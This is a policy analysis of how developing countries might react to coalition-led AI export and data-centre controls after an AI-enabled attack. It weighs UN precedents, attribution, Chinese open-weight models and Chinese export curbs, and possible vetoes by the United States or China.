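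The Russian text opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and called for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Developing countries have made both demands for years. But the Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 did not vote for the text. Some may have objected to Russia as the sponsor. Either way, the coalition would probably not face a united vote against its controls.

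### Three predictions

One prediction is that most developing countries would accept the controls after an attack, because they would be more afraid and under more outside pressure. Few governments would want to defend the free sale of a technology that had just killed thousands of people. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 in 2004 despite its objections, partly because casting the only vote against it would have looked terrible. The coalition could also threaten to stop selling chips to countries that could get them almost nowhere else. Small states may need little persuading that AI is dangerous, since Barbados has already co-hosted a summit on AI safety.

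This prediction fits the first vote better than the years after it. Cai and Guan observe that many developing countries rank AI priorities such as crop warnings and public health above catastrophic risk. Fear of an attack on another continent would fade, while the cost of reporting and inspections would continue. Governments might also come to believe that very capable AI is essential to their development, which Abungu and colleagues warn would lead them to support weaker rules.

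A second prediction is that governments would accept the controls in exchange for benefits. This prediction has held up best for countries that have something to offer in return. India got nuclear trade in 2008, and the Gulf states got chips in 2025. American analysts have already suggested terms for other countries. In *The Other AI Race*, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) want Washington to help American companies build data centres and public-service systems in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, those countries would align with American export controls, meet security standards and remove Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

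Guterres made a similar connection at the Bridgetown summit, where he called for stronger safety rules and mentioned his proposed fund to help countries build AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Cai and Guan make the case for payment more bluntly. They argue that taking part in discussions is not enough, and that inclusion depends on whether a country can test models and get compute.

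An attack would probably let the coalition offer developing countries less access to AI technology in return for joining, because it would raise the penalty for staying out. A developing country could get better terms a year later, once the coalition had learned how much it depended on foreign customs officers, but by then many governments would already have signed.

The third prediction is that governments will formally accept controls but enforce them weakly. A government could pass a law and send a report to the United Nations, then never hire people to inspect data centres. This would cost little and avoid a quarrel with the United States. The best argument for the prediction is that nobody has to plan this outcome, so it could happen even to a government that meant to comply.

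South Africa has more data centres and trained officials than most of its neighbours, but its plans for governing AI still went far beyond the staff it had. In April 2026 it published a draft AI policy that provided for a national council, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety institute and an insurance fund. According to Cai and Guan, South Africa lacked the money and staff for these bodies, and it withdrew the draft after AI-generated fake citations were found in it.

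Most developing countries would most likely agree to the rules formally but enforce them weakly, at least in the first few years. A dozen or so with large data centres, busy ports or a lot of capital would probably get paid and enforce the rules better, because the coalition would check on them and could stop the payments. A large group of countries is unlikely to openly refuse chip licensing or data-centre reporting. They are more likely to refuse a ban on open-weight models, because many countries already use them.

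The coalition's behavior in the first weeks could shift some countries from one outcome to another. Abungu and colleagues argue that if developing countries have to fight for a voice in AI rules, they will be deeply suspicious and offer weak support. A short consultation would give them little influence, but it would be easy for the coalition to hold and might make developing countries' officials more willing to respond when the coalition contacts them.

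### How the details of the attack would matter

These predictions assume a coalition of rich countries reacting to an attack whose source is reasonably clear. Three details could change them.

Governments' choices would depend partly on where the victims lived. If they lived in a rich country, the coalition backing AI controls would act fast and put heavy pressure on all other countries, as the United States did after the September 2001 attacks. Governments would quickly give their formal agreement, but many would privately see the controls as someone else's security policy.

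If the victims lived in Nigeria or Indonesia, that country's government could lead the demand for controls. Other developing countries would then find it much harder to call the controls a rich countries' project, and would have better reasons to enforce them. However, the coalition would feel less urgency and might express sympathy without imposing binding rules on its own companies. Being the victim also wouldn't guarantee a country good treatment, as Iran learned after Iraq's chemical attacks.

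Developing countries' response would depend partly on whose model the attackers used. If it was a closed American model, they would ask why they should accept inspections because an American company had failed to control its product. Washington could deal with the immediate danger alone, since the June order took a model offline within hours. A proposal that also put binding duties on American developers could win wide support, but one that only tightened chip export controls would look like a pretext. Developing countries would then be even more likely to agree formally and enforce the rules poorly.

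If the attack used an open-weight Chinese model, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, so the coalition would probably push to ban the publication of similar models. A ban would hurt ministries, universities and small companies that had nothing to do with the attack. China would have to choose between defending its developers and joining the restrictions, and many developing countries would wait to see what it did.

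Governments' choices after an attack could depend on how clearly it was attributed. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers may have records of what the attackers asked the model. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, because users run it on their own machines. Attribution would therefore often be easier with a closed American model, although other governments would have to trust an American company's account of the evidence.

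Governments could respectably refuse AI controls after an attack if the evidence about it were disputed. In early 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Six elected members, Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, came under strong American pressure but would not commit their votes to a resolution clearing the way for war, and its sponsors withdrew it. France had also threatened a veto, but several of the six held out even though they depended on American trade or aid. The Council had passed Resolution 1373 unanimously after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the evidence was far stronger, though none of the six had a seat then.

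Developing countries would cooperate most willingly with the coalition after a clearly attributed attack that used a closed American model against one of them, if the new rules also bound American companies. They would be least willing after an attack on a rich country that the coalition blamed on an open Chinese model, if that attribution was disputed.

### Chinese models and chips as an alternative

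A government that refused the controls would need another supplier. China is the only plausible one, and it could provide models far more easily than chips.

Lu and Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025 that China could not make enough AI chips for its own use, let alone for export. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. But running a finished model does not always require the best chips, and DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei chips. China could perhaps spare enough hardware to keep a friendly government's hospitals and ministries running, although it could not replace the chips in Malaysia's data centres.

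Chinese models are a better substitute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A model a few months behind is usually good enough for a bank or a clinic. The estimate is more than a year old and measures general ability, so it may understate the gap in areas such as hacking, where American companies withhold some systems from the public. In June 2026, though, a Chinese open-weight model found the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

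According to Lu and Winter-Levy, Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia also typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones.

States that refused AI controls could not count on this supply. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited the danger of "non-state actors" and others attacking critical infrastructure and government systems. Western suppliers have used much the same argument for decades, and China has often criticised them for it.

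China's draft export controls would restrict exports of the core technology behind the country's largest and best models, including their weights. The thresholds include two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure the American Diffusion Rule used for closed models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the wider proposal, which also covers biotechnology and solar power, would ban exports of 14 of its 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. Exporters already have to register transfers while the government decides.

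The exemptions are generous for now:

- Open-source technology already in the public domain is not covered, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences.

- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

- A Chinese company that runs a model on its own servers abroad could also qualify for an automatic licence.

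Two of these exemptions leave the Chinese company in control of the model, so a government that used them to avoid the risk of an American shutdown would still be exposed to a Chinese one. Only downloading the weights avoids this, and the draft gives Beijing a way to slow their release.

Beijing has so far tried to reassure users. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to Chinese state television said companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in a July speech, and thinks China has not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could cut off its models if it wanted to.

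Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An attack that used a Chinese model would probably speed up this shift. China might then restrict new open-weight models at the same time as the coalition did, leaving refusing states with only the versions they had already downloaded.

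A country that mainly wants to run existing models on existing chips could therefore refuse with little harm, but refusal would soon hurt countries planning large new data centres.

### A refusal in Washington or Beijing

All of this assumes that someone proposes a binding rule and that it reaches developing countries. The United States or China could block it before then.

At the Security Council on 24 November 2026, Guterres asked for common standards for frontier AI and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The United States has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. It also voted against the October resolution on autonomous weapons, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The Geneva conference that was considering negotiations on these weapons the following month works by consensus,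 so one large military power can block what 163 states want.

An attack might change American policy, particularly if Americans were among the dead. In July 2001 the United States refused biological weapons inspections, but two months later it sponsored Resolution 1373, whose duties fell mostly on other governments. A similar reversal on AI is easy to imagine if the new rules dealt with foreign data centres and chip smugglers, but harder to imagine if they sent international inspectors to OpenAI.

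China would then have the deciding vote. It supports UN rules on AI in general, and its draft controls show that it also worries about private attackers, so it could accept a resolution requiring every state to stop terrorists from using AI. But it would almost certainly veto one that gave legal force to American limits on chips.

If that happened, the coalition would probably fall back on export-control orders, which don't require foreign votes. It would still have to ask Malaysian and Singaporean officials to help enforce them.
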